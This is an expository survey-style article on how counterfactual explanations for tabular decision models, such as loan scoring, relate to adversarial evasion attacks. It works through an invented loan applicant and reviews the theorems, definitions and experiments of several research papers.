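# Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples in Tabular Decisions

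## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and evasion attacks on tabular records

Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to make decisions about people. Many of these models work on a tabular record, which describes a case as a fixed list of named features such as income, open loans and age. The model computes a score from the record, and the institution approves the cases whose score reaches a threshold. Researchers in two fields study how small a change to a record would reverse the decision. Researchers on explanation look for such changes so that a rejected person can learn what would have led to approval. Researchers on adversarial machine learning, a branch of computer security, look for them to learn how an attacker could fool the model. Their methods overlap heavily, and both fields have used lending as a test case.

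### An invented loan application

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a woman applying for a loan through a bank's online portal. The form asks for her age, salary, capital, open loans and number of pets. The bank built its model from its own past lending data, in which people with more pets repaid more often, so having more pets improves an applicant's chances. Freiesleben suggests that pet owners might repay more often because pets are expensive and their owners tend to have more money, or because people with pets more often have children and are more reliable. He took the pet example from Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, who wrote about a bank customer putting false information on an application.

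The case that follows is a smaller version of his. It is illustrative, and no lender uses these weights. Write I for yearly income in tens of thousands of euros, L for the number of open loans, and P for the number of pets that the applicant declares. Then

score = 2I − 2L + P − 5

and the lender approves any record with a score of 0 or more. The records that score exactly 0 make up the decision boundary, here the flat surface 2I − 2L + P = 5. The applicant earns 30,000 euros, has two open loans and declares no pets. Her record is (3, 2, 0), her score is 6 − 4 + 0 − 5 = −3, and the lender turns her down. Three changes to a single feature would each have brought her to approval.

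| Route | New record (I, L, P) | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 15,000 euros more | (4.5, 2, 0) | 9 − 4 + 0 − 5 = 0 |
| Repay both loans | (3, 0, 0) | 6 − 0 + 0 − 5 = 1 |
| Declare three pets | (3, 2, 3) | 6 − 4 + 3 − 5 = 0 |

Repaying only one loan would leave her score at −1. She could also reach exactly 0 by combining 5,000 euros more income with one loan fewer, the same figures that Freiesleben gives his own applicant as an explanation.

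The lender wants to know whether she will repay. This is the true outcome, as opposed to the score, and the arithmetic above does not involve it.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the rejected person a nearby record that the model would have decided differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea into the debate about automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They discussed the European Union's data protection law, which they read as containing no legally binding right to an explanation, and companies that have reasons to keep their models secret. In their standard example, a lender refuses a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. (The income route in the invented case uses the same two figures, in euros.) Such a statement can help someone understand the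 decision, contest it, or change something before applying again, and the lender can provide it without revealing how the model works.

The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactual conditionals, in which "if S, then Q" holds when Q is true in the possible world closest to ours where S is true. Wachter and colleagues apply this to beliefs by saying that q explains someone's belief that p if they would stop believing p were q false. Their footnoted example is a person who thinks somebody is trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. Her star sign explains the belief, though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Likewise, a counterfactual explanation of a model's decision shows what the score depends on, sensible or not, so "with three pets you would have been approved" is an accurate explanation of the invented lender's decision.

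In machine learning the closest precedent that Wachter and colleagues found was work by David Martens and Foster Provost, who looked for the words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it "adult". That method could only delete words. A general version, for features like income, needs a way to measure how near two records are, and the choice matters a good deal. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the differences feature by feature, after dividing each by that feature's typical spread:

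d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Here x is the original record, x′ is the alternative, and MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose that in the lender's data this deviation is 10,000 euros for income, one loan for loans and one pet for pets. The income route then has length 1.5, the loan route 2 and the pet route 3. If the deviation for income were half as large, the income route would have length 3, and repaying both loans would be the shortest route. If more than half of all applicants declare no pets, the median absolute deviation for pets is zero, so the formula divides by zero and somebody has to choose a scale by hand.

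Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce changes to only a few features, which people find easier to grasp, while straight-line distance favours small changes to many features. With the original spreads, the mixed change (5,000 euros and one loan) and the income route are equally near under the summed distance, at 1.5 each. Under straight-line distance, the mixed change is nearer, at about 1.1 against 1.5.

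Wachter and colleagues ran into the scaling problem when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. An unscaled distance produced a counterfactual with an impossible grade average of 8.4 and almost the same exam score. When they scaled each difference by the feature's spread, the counterfactual for the same student and model had a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

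### Recourse, and which features can change

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that they can act on. Other definitions exist, and *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) sorts them out by separating the question of what profile would have led to a loan for a rejected applicant from the question of what actions would have led to that profile. The second question is harder because actions also affect other features, so answering it takes some knowledge of cause and effect. The term algorithmic recourse commonly covers both answers, a counterfactual or the actions that lead to it, when offered as advice. Recourse cost is the distance between the person's record and the counterfactual, or the effort needed to get from one to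 the other.

Advice is useful only if a person can follow it, so this literature sorts features by whether a person can change them. Ustun and colleagues distinguish immutable features such as age, conditionally immutable ones such as holding a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose, and actionable ones such as income. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) adds an intermediate case, such as a credit score, which can change only as a result of other things the person does. More recent methods build in similar limits. *ElliCE* (2026) freezes immutable features during the search and keeps others within a range, so that education cannot fall and debt cannot rise.

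Given such limits, Ustun and colleagues search for the easiest permitted action that turns a rejection into an approval. Their models are linear, like the invented score, and compare a weighted sum with a threshold. An integer programming solver, software that finds the best combination of discrete choices, either returns the easiest action or proves that none exists. The method can also list several alternatives for one person. In their made-up example, one alternative is to go from five credit cards to three. The invented applicant would have no recourse if the lender dropped the question about pets and she could neither repay her loans early nor earn more than 40,000 euros, because her best reachable score would then be 8 − 4 − 5 = −1.

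Pets count as actionable under any of these schemes, since a person can acquire them, but the bank does not check whether an applicant owns any. A lender can compare a stated income with payslips and stated loans with credit records. Freiesleben points out that there is often no official document that proves ownership of a fish or a bird. The recourse literature's categories cover whether a feature can change but not whether anyone verifies it.

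### Adversarial examples and evasion attacks

Verification is the attacker's concern. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model decides it wrongly. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who worked on image classifiers. For an image x and a label l of their choosing, they searched for the smallest change r to the pixels that would make the classifier f give that label:

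minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

with every pixel staying inside its valid range. On every network they studied, and for every image they tried, they found an altered version that people could hardly tell from the original and that the network got wrong. Ordinary noise did nothing comparable. In one test on handwritten digits, noise so strong that the digits were barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while the much fainter adversarial changes fooled the network every time. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some that had learned from different data.

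An evasion attack submits an adversarial example to a trained model. (Tampering with the training data is called poisoning.) Such attacks are older than the term "adversarial example". *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) showed how to evade several widely used kinds of classifier by following the gradient, the direction in which the model's output changes fastest. Freiesleben points back further, to a 2004 paper by Nilesh Dalvi and co-authors on classical models. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a retrospective on ten years of the field, treats evasion as an optimisation problem in which the attacker tries to make the classifier give a wrong answer with as much confidence as possible. NIST, the United States standards agency, now lists evasion among the most widely studied attacks on machine learning.

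In the loan case, the attack requires no computation. The applicant, who owns no pets, enters 3 in the field for number of pets and gets the loan.

Adversarial training defends a model by training it on the worst perturbation of each example within a set distance, the attack radius. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form, mixing a changing pool of adversarial examples into the training set. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then gave a faster way to generate adversarial examples.

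### Why a table is not an image

Szegedy and colleagues assume that a change too small to see does not alter what a picture shows, which is a safe assumption for most pictures. Anyone who looks at the altered picture can confirm that the change is tiny and that the classifier's new answer is wrong, but they can't confirm either by looking at an altered row in a table.

An adversarial change to a tabular record is easy to see. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same standard attack to a photograph of a sleeping koala and a medical record from a diabetes dataset. The photograph looks unchanged, but the altered numbers in the medical record stand out immediately because a row has only a few entries and each one means something.

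The entries also have different units. Pixels all use the same scale and are much alike, so a single number can reasonably measure how much an image has changed. In the loan record, one unit of I is 10,000 euros and one unit of P is one pet. The features also constrain one another and have limits of their own. He and colleagues give the example of age and age group, which have to change together. Freiesleben gives the example of an applicant with 20 pets and an income of 10,000 euros, which is possible but very unlikely. Researchers call the region of possible records in which real cases occur the data manifold. A record can be close to a real person's by the chosen distance measure and still lie well outside this region.

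The main difference between images and tabular records is that the right answer is harder to establish for a record. Most people can say what a photograph shows, but Ballet and colleagues note that judging a table takes expert knowledge. In lending, even an expert has to guess, because the applicant has not yet repaid or defaulted. A counterfactual record is harder still to judge, because it describes the applicant as she might have been, for example with an income of 45,000 euros and two open loans, and no one will observe whether she would have repaid in that case. An image researcher can therefore recognise a flipped decision as a mistake by looking at the picture, while calling a flipped loan decision a mistake requires an argument.

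Ballet and colleagues propose a replacement for invisibility, based on what a loan officer is likely to scrutinise. They multiply the change in each feature by a weight for that feature's importance to an expert, and call the length of the resulting vector the attack's perceptibility. In the invented case, the pet route (three units) is less perceptible than the income route (one and a half units) if the weight on pets is less than half the weight on income. The researchers built an algorithm to minimise perceptibility and ran it against neural networks on four credit datasets. It fooled the networks almost 95% of the time, and 86% of the time on the dataset where it did worst. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, an attack from the image literature, but they fell on features with less weight.

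These success rates are good, but the experiment is little evidence of how real loan officers would respond, because no expert looked at the altered records. The weights were each feature's correlation with the outcome, used in place of expert judgement. The algorithm also treated whole-number features as continuous, so it could in principle have produced a record with 2.4 pets, an error a human reader would catch.

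He and colleagues proposed seven properties for judging whether an attack on a table would escape notice. The altered record should be close to the original, differ in few features, fit the overall distribution of the data, leave features with a narrow spread alone, leave immutable features alone, keep every value within its valid range, and respect the links between features. They measured five attacks against these properties and found that the attacks that flipped more decisions tended to be easier to notice. The applicant's declaration of three pets satisfies most of the properties, since it changes one entry to a believable value that contradicts nothing else on the form. It may fail the one about narrow spread, because if nearly everybody declares no pets or one, three is a large change.

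Good recourse has much the same requirements. It should also stay close to the person's record, change few features, leave age alone and describe somebody who could exist. None of these requirements tests whether the applicant would repay. She crosses the same decision boundary whether she earns 15,000 euros more, repays two loans or declares three pets. Some researchers conclude that explainers and attackers are solving the same problem, while others distinguish them by whether the true outcome also changes.

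## The case that the two are the same search problem

Freiesleben writes the common problem in one line and attributes it to both literatures. Given a record x, a model f and a desired output y_des, find the record x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y_des)

The first term is the distance from the old record to the new one. The second is a penalty for the gap between the model's output on the new record and the target output, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The formula doesn't include the reason for the search, so a bank employee drafting a rejection letter and a fraudster drafting an application could solve the same problem.

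When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, they pointed out the resemblance to adversarial examples. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and they called this "a counterfactual by a different name". They recommended borrowing the attackers' optimisation techniques, which already worked on very large networks. But they noted that the standard attacks changed many variables slightly, whereas an explanation should change only a few. They also warned that a counterfactual must describe a possible case as well as a close one, because the altered images seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images.

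*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) studied the resemblance with theorems and measurements. It paired Wachter's counterfactual method with two attacks, DeepFool and one by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, because all three follow the model's gradient. It paired C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method from Pawelczyk's earlier work, with the natural adversarial attack of Zhengli Zhao and co-authors, because both use a generative model that has learned what real records look like.

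### The linear case

For Wachter's method, Pawelczyk and colleagues minimise

(f(x′) − s)² + λ |x′ − x|²

where f is the score, s is the target score and |·| is straight-line length. Here λ multiplies the distance, so a small λ does the work that a large one does in Freiesleben's formula. (Wachter and colleagues, who put λ on the penalty, raise it until the counterfactual comes close enough to the target. Pawelczyk and colleagues repeat that instruction, but in their version λ has to fall.)

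Suppose the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b. Write δ for the change x′ − x and m for the gap to the target score, s − f(x). The objective becomes

(w·δ − m)² + λ |δ|²

Any part of δ at right angles to w makes the change longer without moving the score, so the best δ points along w and has the form t w for some number t. Substituting gives (t|w|² − m)² + λ t²|w|². Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives t = m / (λ + |w|²), and therefore

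δ = m w / (λ + |w|²)

On a linear model, DeepFool takes the shortest path to the decision boundary, δ = −f(x) w / |w|². If the target score is 0, then m = −f(x), and this formula differs from Wachter's only by the λ in Wachter's denominator. As λ goes to 0, Wachter's change approaches DeepFool's.

The invented lender's score, 2I − 2L + P − 5, has w = (2, −2, 1) and |w|² = 9. The rejected applicant's score is −3, so m = 3. The shortest change that brings her to the boundary is 3/9 of w, or (0.667, −0.667, 0.333), and its length is 1. She would need 6,667 euros more income, two thirds of a loan fewer and a third of a pet more. With λ = 1, Wachter's method multiplies w by 3/10 instead, which leaves her with a score of −0.3, so the lender would reject her again even if she followed the advice exactly.

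No positive λ closes the gap. The shortfall is mλ / (λ + |w|²), which is about 0.03 when λ is 0.1 and about 0.003 when λ is 0.01. It remains because the penalty for missing the target is squared, so very close to the target, moving closer reduces the penalty by less than it increases the distance term. An institution that wants valid counterfactuals can aim at a target slightly above its threshold. With λ = 0.1 and a target of 0.1, the applicant's new score is about 0.07, and the lender approves her.

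The Carlini–Wagner objective has a different penalty. For a model with two classes, Pawelczyk and colleagues write it as

c · max(0, −2f(x′)) + |x′ − x|²

The penalty is zero for any approved record and otherwise grows linearly with the distance below the threshold. Its slope stays constant up to the boundary, so a large enough c moves the record all the way there. Along the direction w, the minimum lies at t = c as long as that leaves the score below 0. The record reaches the boundary when c = m/|w|², which is 1/3 in the invented case. A larger c moves it no further, because the penalty is already zero beyond the boundary and moving further only adds distance.

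| Method | Setting | Change in (I, L, P) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | λ = 1 | (0.6, −0.6, 0.3) | −0.3 |
| Wachter's method | λ = 0.1 | (0.659, −0.659, 0.330) | −0.03 |
| Carlini–Wagner | c = 0.2 | (0.4, −0.4, 0.2) | −1.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | any c of at least 1/3 | (0.667, −0.667, 0.333) | 0 |
| DeepFool | none | (0.667, −0.667, 0.333) | 0 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove the equivalence with the Carlini–Wagner attack as λ goes to 0, with c = m/|w|². They use t = c as the general solution, but that formula holds only up to the boundary, and the attack is less sensitive to its setting than their theorem suggests.

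In a draft, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) gave a different condition, λ = |w|²/(|w|² − 1), and claimed that Wachter's method then reaches the target exactly. For the invented lender this λ is 9/8, and the applicant's score stops at −0.33, short of the target. The published version replaced the condition with the limit.

The same theorems also bound how far apart the methods' records can be when λ is not close to 0, but the bounds are loose. With λ = 1 and c = 1/3, Wachter's record and the Carlini–Wagner record for the invented applicant are 0.1 apart, but the bound is 8. As λ approaches 0, the bound grows without limit while the true difference shrinks to 0. This happens because the proof multiplies the length of w by the size of a matrix, and that size depends mostly on directions at right angles to w, in which neither method moves. The argument relies instead on the closed-form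 solutions, which give the exact difference, mλ / (|w|(λ + |w|²)). This is proportional to m, so the nearer a person is to the threshold, the more closely an explanation and an attack agree.

### Searching among plausible records

None of the three gradient methods checks whether the record it produces resembles any real person's. C-CHVAE addresses this with a variational autoencoder, which pairs an encoder network that compresses records into short codes with a decoder network that rebuilds records from those codes. The method encodes the rejected person's record, then searches outward from that code until it finds one that decodes to a record the model approves. Because the decoder learned from real records, its output should stay near the data manifold. A small change in the code also changes several features at once, in combinations that occurred in the data.

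C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial attack both look for the code nearest to the person's own code that decodes to a record with a different decision. They differ in their choice of generative model. The attack uses a generative adversarial network, with a separately trained inverter that turns records into codes. Pawelczyk and colleagues show, by substituting symbols, that the two objectives coincide if both methods use the same generator and inverter and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed, though it normally fixes protected ones.

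They also give a bound for this pair. If L limits how fast the decoder's output can change as the code changes, and r₁ and r₂ are the distances from the original code at which the two methods succeed, the two resulting records are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart. This follows from the triangle inequality and would hold equally for two codes on opposite sides of the original, so only the experiments could show whether the two methods pick similar records.

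### The experiments on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Pawelczyk and colleagues first ran the methods on 5,000 artificial points from two overlapping clouds, using a logistic regression model to separate them. Wachter's method and DeepFool produced identical records. The Carlini–Wagner attack produced records close to these, and the two manifold methods agreed better for points near the boundary.

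They then used three public datasets. Adult has 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. COMPAS has 10,000 criminal defendants, and the task, as the researchers describe it, is to decide on release on bail. German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. The two were about equally accurate, at 83% and 84% on Adult, 84% and 85% on COMPAS, and 71% and 72% on German Credit. The researchers scaled all features to lie between 0 and 1 and gave each category its own column. For records the model had decided unfavourably, every method then searched for a record the model would decide favourably.

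One measure of agreement is how often the counterfactual and the adversarial example for the same person match. They match if the straight-line distance between them, divided by the square root of the number of columns, is below a threshold of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. Wachter's counterfactuals matched the adversarial examples from DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack even at strict thresholds, and the manifold methods matched more often still. The 0.1 threshold is quite loose. In a table with 20 columns, two records that differ by 40% of the full range in one column and agree in all the others still match, since 0.4 divided by the square root of 20 is 0.09.

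The other measure, Spearman's rank correlation, ranks the features by how much each method changed them and compares the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages were as follows, where LR is logistic regression and NN is the neural network.

| Dataset and model | Wachter / Carlini–Wagner | Wachter / DeepFool | Wachter / natural attack | C-CHVAE / Carlini–Wagner | C-CHVAE / DeepFool | C-CHVAE / natural attack |
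|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LR | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| COMPAS, NN | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Adult, LR | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adult, NN | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| German Credit, LR | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| German Credit, NN | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Each counterfactual method agreed best with an attack from its own family, gradient-based or manifold-based, with correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. Correlations across families ranged from 0.44 to 0.86, and some varied widely from person to person (0.57 ± 0.35 for Wachter's method and the natural attack on COMPAS with logistic regression). The search technique is therefore a much better predictor of which features change than the purpose of the search. Wachter's explanations were more similar to DeepFool's adversarial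 examples than to the natural attack's, while C-CHVAE's were more similar to the natural attack's.

Some of this agreement comes from the set-up. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the natural attack the encoder and decoder they had trained for C-CHVAE. Both methods therefore searched the same codes in widening rings around the same starting point, which is the condition under which the proposition makes them identical. The correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 in the last column confirm that the code behaved as the proposition predicts, but they don't show how an attacker with a separate generative model would fare.

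The correlations for the gradient methods are more informative. On logistic regression, all three methods should move the record along w, which would give a correlation of 1, but the correlations were between 0.88 and 0.95. The shortfall probably comes from step-by-step optimisers that stop early and from the Carlini–Wagner rule that every value stay within its range. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the length of the change. For the invented applicant, Wachter's changes with λ = 1 and λ = 0.1 correlate perfectly, though one leaves her about ten times as far below the threshold as the other.

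### What the comparison assumes

Pawelczyk and colleagues let every method change every feature, including age and sex, because attacks normally do. They point out that a method can keep immutable features fixed by following the gradient only in the others, and the algebra still holds. If neither method may change the number of pets, the shortest change for the invented applicant is (0.75, −0.75, 0), with length 1.06, and DeepFool and Wachter's method both still find it.

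In practice, an explainer and an attacker optimize the same objective over different sets of permitted records, so they get different answers. The explainer leaves out features the applicant cannot change, while the attacker avoids those the lender will check. If the lender verifies income and loans, the attacker can only change the pet entry, which takes a change of length 3. An explainer whose rules exclude pets offers the change of length 1.06.

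The choice of distance also separates the two problems. The analysis uses straight-line length throughout, in place of Wachter's scaled sum of differences. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that dividing by the spreads is only a rescaling, which their formulas can absorb. This is true if both sides rescale in the same way. If the spread of income in the lender's data were 5,000 euros rather than 10,000, the shortest rescaled change for the applicant would be 2,500 euros more income, one loan fewer and half a pet. An attacker who did not rescale would still arrive at (0.667, −0.667, 0.333).

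Summing the differences instead of measuring straight-line distance can alter which change is smallest, so it is not just a rescaling. With equal spreads, DeepFool's change has a summed distance of 1.67, while changing income alone has a summed distance of 1.5. Someone following the original method would never mention pets here, because a pet moves the score half as far as either of the other two features does.

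The theorems also require the score to be linear, or nearly linear, between the old record and the new one. For the neural networks, the researchers computed the bounds from a linear approximation at each person's record. This approximation is good for small changes but may be poor for large ones, so the analysis is least useful for people far below the threshold, who would need to change most.

Within these limits, the result is strong for gradient methods. Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking how a decision maker could distinguish an attack from a counterfactual explanation, and whether lenders who issue such explanations are tricking their own models. In the linear case with shared settings, both methods produce the same record, so nobody can tell from the record which method produced it. Whether the lender has tricked its model depends on the true outcome, which their comparison leaves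 out.

### Tree ensembles

Tabular models are often ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests and boosted trees. The gradient argument fails for these ensembles because their output changes only in jumps at thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes how these thresholds divide the range of each continuous feature into a finite number of intervals. Records in the same intervals get the same score, so the search for the nearest approved record becomes a choice among a finite, though often enormous, number of interval combinations.

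Suppose the invented lender replaces its score with a small decision tree. The tree approves anyone who declares three or more pets, and it approves everyone else only if they earn at least 40,000 euros and have at most one loan. It rejects the applicant's record, (3, 2, 0). The nearest approved record is (4, 1, 0), at a straight-line distance of 1.41. Declaring three pets would move the record a distance of 3.

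Attackers and explainers have both turned this search into a formal optimisation problem. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) reports that earlier researchers searched for the minimal perturbations needed to evade random forests and boosted trees, and found both kinds of model highly vulnerable. To find explanations, Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, use mixed-integer programming, which optimises over yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities together. Their search takes seconds even on large ensembles and returns a provably nearest counterfactual, whereas the results of earlier heuristics depended on the starting point. They also build an isolation forest, a model that flags outliers, into the same program to steer the search towards plausible records.

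*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares solvers that encode the same high-level problem differently. MACE turns the search into a series of logical satisfiability questions. OCEAN is Parmentier and Vidal's mixed-integer program. The newer CPCF uses constraint programming, which can keep the either-or structure of the trees instead of translating it into linear equations. The shared problem requires the target class to win by a small margin, so the counterfactual cannot fall just short of approval as Wachter's does.

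For trees the equivalence therefore needs no approximation. Two solvers that each find a provably nearest record, with the same distance measure and the same permitted changes, must return records at the same distance, whoever runs them, though the records may differ if several are equally near. This applies to exact solvers. A gradient-based method, such as the one *FOCUS* (2019) uses to search for counterfactuals in tree ensembles, may not find the nearest record. The paper's related-work section treats adversarial examples as counterfactuals whose new prediction is incorrect.

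### Duality between reasons and adversarial examples

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, connect the two subjects by logic, using a different kind of explanation. They define an explanation of a decision as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees it, whatever the other features are. A counterexample is a minimal set of values that guarantees some other decision. Their main theorem is that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one feature. In the small tree above, the two explanations for the rejection are an income below 40,000 euros with fewer than three pets, and two or more loans with fewer than three pets. The two counterexamples are three or more pets, and an income of at least 40,000 euros with at most one loan. Both explanations conflict with the first counterexample on pets, and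 they conflict with the second on income and loans respectively.

Explanations and counterexamples conflict so closely that a complete list of either yields a complete list of the other. The explanations are the smallest consistent sets formed by taking one feature from each counterexample and reversing its value. Ignatiev and colleagues also find the nearest adversarial example this way, by taking the counterexample nearest to the person's record and filling in the features it leaves open with the person's own values. For the applicant, this again gives (4, 1, 0), which is also her nearest counterfactual because they define an adversarial example as the closest record with a different prediction, whether or not that prediction is wrong.

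Their experiment was a small demonstration. They trained neural networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, for instance 5 from 6, reduced the pixels to black and white, and let only a small patch vary (20 pixels for the 5 and 7 for the 6). Each image had a single counterexample, whose pixel values were the opposite of those in the explanations. Larger cases are hard because several steps of the algorithm are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves them quickly in general, and because the number of explanations can grow exponentially.

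The 2019 theorem covers a decision everywhere in the feature space. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes it from a later result about one person's record. That result relates the sets of features that are enough to keep the decision when held fixed to the sets that can flip it when changed. Each minimal set of one kind shares at least one feature with every set of the other. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) restricts this result to records within a chosen distance of that person's. A sufficient reason is then a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, rules out any adversarial example within that distance.

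Within a distance of 1.5 of the applicant, the tree approves her only if her income and her number of loans both change, so holding either one fixed keeps her rejected. Within a distance of 1, no change gets her approved, so there is nothing to explain in this sense. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) concludes that if changing a set of features can flip the decision within a given distance, then an adversarial example within that distance changes only those features. A lender that certifies its model against all perturbations up to some size therefore also certifies that no rejected applicant has a counterfactual within that distance.

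### One search for both purposes on credit scorecards

Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, use the altered records from a single search both to explain individual decisions and to find weaknesses in credit scorecards, the models lenders use to score retail borrowers. They argue that lenders should validate such models with ideas from adversarial machine learning. The search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered copies of a record, ranks them by a fitness function, and combines and mutates the better ones. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on trees as well as on neural networks. Mutation permutes the values that a feature takes in the data, so the search avoids fractional counts such as 1.33 loans.

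Calling the result a weakness of the model requires assuming, as Hashemi and Fathi do, that the altered record keeps the original's true label. An applicant who would have defaulted would then still default after the change. That is believable if the change is three pets she lists on the form but does not own, but much less so if it is an extra 15,000 euros a year. A search that can return either record counts both as errors of the scorecard.

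## The case that the true outcome tells them apart

Freiesleben separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals by asking whether the model is right about the new record. An adversarial example has to be a mistake by the model, whereas a counterfactual may or may not be one. An explainer and an attacker who run the same search can get the same record, but this does not show that explanations and attacks are the same thing. He compares them to the peaks and valleys of a smooth curve, which differ even though both are found by solving for where the slope is zero.

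In his main argument, he imagines an image classifier that gives the right answer for every picture that has one. Starting from a handwritten 3, a search for the nearest picture with a different answer will still find something, perhaps a 9 that resembles the 3. That picture is a useful counterfactual, since it shows what the classifier relies on to tell a 3 from a 9. But nobody can fool a classifier that is always right, so this one has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The two therefore can't be the same thing, contrary to what Wachter and colleagues had suggested.

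Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, which concerns distance from the original record. An attacker can use any record that is close enough, and may prefer one further past the boundary because it fools other models more reliably. An explanation should describe the closest record, because a more distant one may include changes that made no difference. In the invented case, a lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with 15,000 euros more income and three pets. She would probably conclude that she needed both, although the income alone would have been enough.

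### Which class contains which

In the published article, Freiesleben fixes a model f, a record x and a distance d. An alternative to x is any record to which the model gives a different answer. A counterfactual is an alternative c at the smallest possible distance:

d(c, x) is minimal subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

An adversarial is an alternative a that lies within a distance ε and that the model gets wrong:

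f(a) ≠ f(x), d(a, x) < ε and f(a) ≠ y_true(a)

ε is how far the attacker is willing to go, and y_true(a) is the correct label for a, usually given by human experts. These definitions cover only records. A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form people can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial. Some records have no correct label, because experts disagree about them or because they are unrealistic, so they cannot be adversarial.

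Neither class contains the other. The nearest alternative is a counterfactual, and it is also an adversarial example if it lies within ε and the model is wrong about it, but not if the model is right. Any other alternative within ε that the model gets wrong is only an adversarial example.

Freiesleben earlier took a different position. *Counterfactual Explanations & Adversarial Examples* (2020), his early draft of the article, defined an adversarial example as a counterfactual that the model misclassifies, and stated as a theorem that every adversarial example is a counterfactual. The one-line proof follows directly from the definition. In the published article he calls that conclusion premature because the two differ in distance. Yet its closing discussion still describes adversarials as special cases of misclassified, more distant counterfactuals. The abstract of his doctoral thesis, Freiesleben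 (2023), likewise calls adversarial examples counterfactual explanations that alter the prediction but not the underlying target. These looser descriptions work only if a counterfactual need not be the nearest alternative. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, also counts adversarial perturbations as counterfactuals.

### The three routes under the definitions

With the scaled sum of differences as d, the invented applicant's three routes to approval fall into the classes as follows.

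| Route | Distance | If she would then repay | If she would then default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 15,000 euros more | 1.5 | Counterfactual | Counterfactual, and also adversarial if ε is above 1.5 |
| Repay both loans | 2 | Neither | Adversarial if ε is above 2 |
| Declare three pets | 3 | Neither | Adversarial if ε is above 3 |

Only the income route, which ties with the mixed change of 5,000 euros and one loan, is a counterfactual. The sentence "with three pets you would have been approved" is true of the model, but it is not a counterfactual explanation under these definitions. Freiesleben uses the wider term contrastive explanation for an understandable presentation of any alternative. The pet record would become the counterfactual if the distance counted each pet less than half as much, as it might with weights like those of Ballet and colleagues, who favour features that an expert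 ignores. Whether a record is a counterfactual therefore depends on the choice of distance.

The requirement to be nearest is also stricter than it needs to be. Its purpose is to keep an explanation from mentioning changes that made no difference, and none of the three routes mentions any. Repaying one loan or declaring two pets would leave the applicant at −1, and any raise below 15,000 euros would also leave her short. It would be enough to require that no part of the change can be dropped. Freiesleben himself gives distance less importance and rests his case on the true outcome. If a researcher relaxes the distance requirement, he says, the result may still be a relevant explanation, but a record that the model gets right is not an attack at all.

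### Whether the changed quantities mean anything

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) accept that the two searches are formally equivalent and look for the difference elsewhere. They ask why the same computation gives a bank customer a plain explanation but produces incomprehensible errors on images. They call this contrast the explanatory divide.

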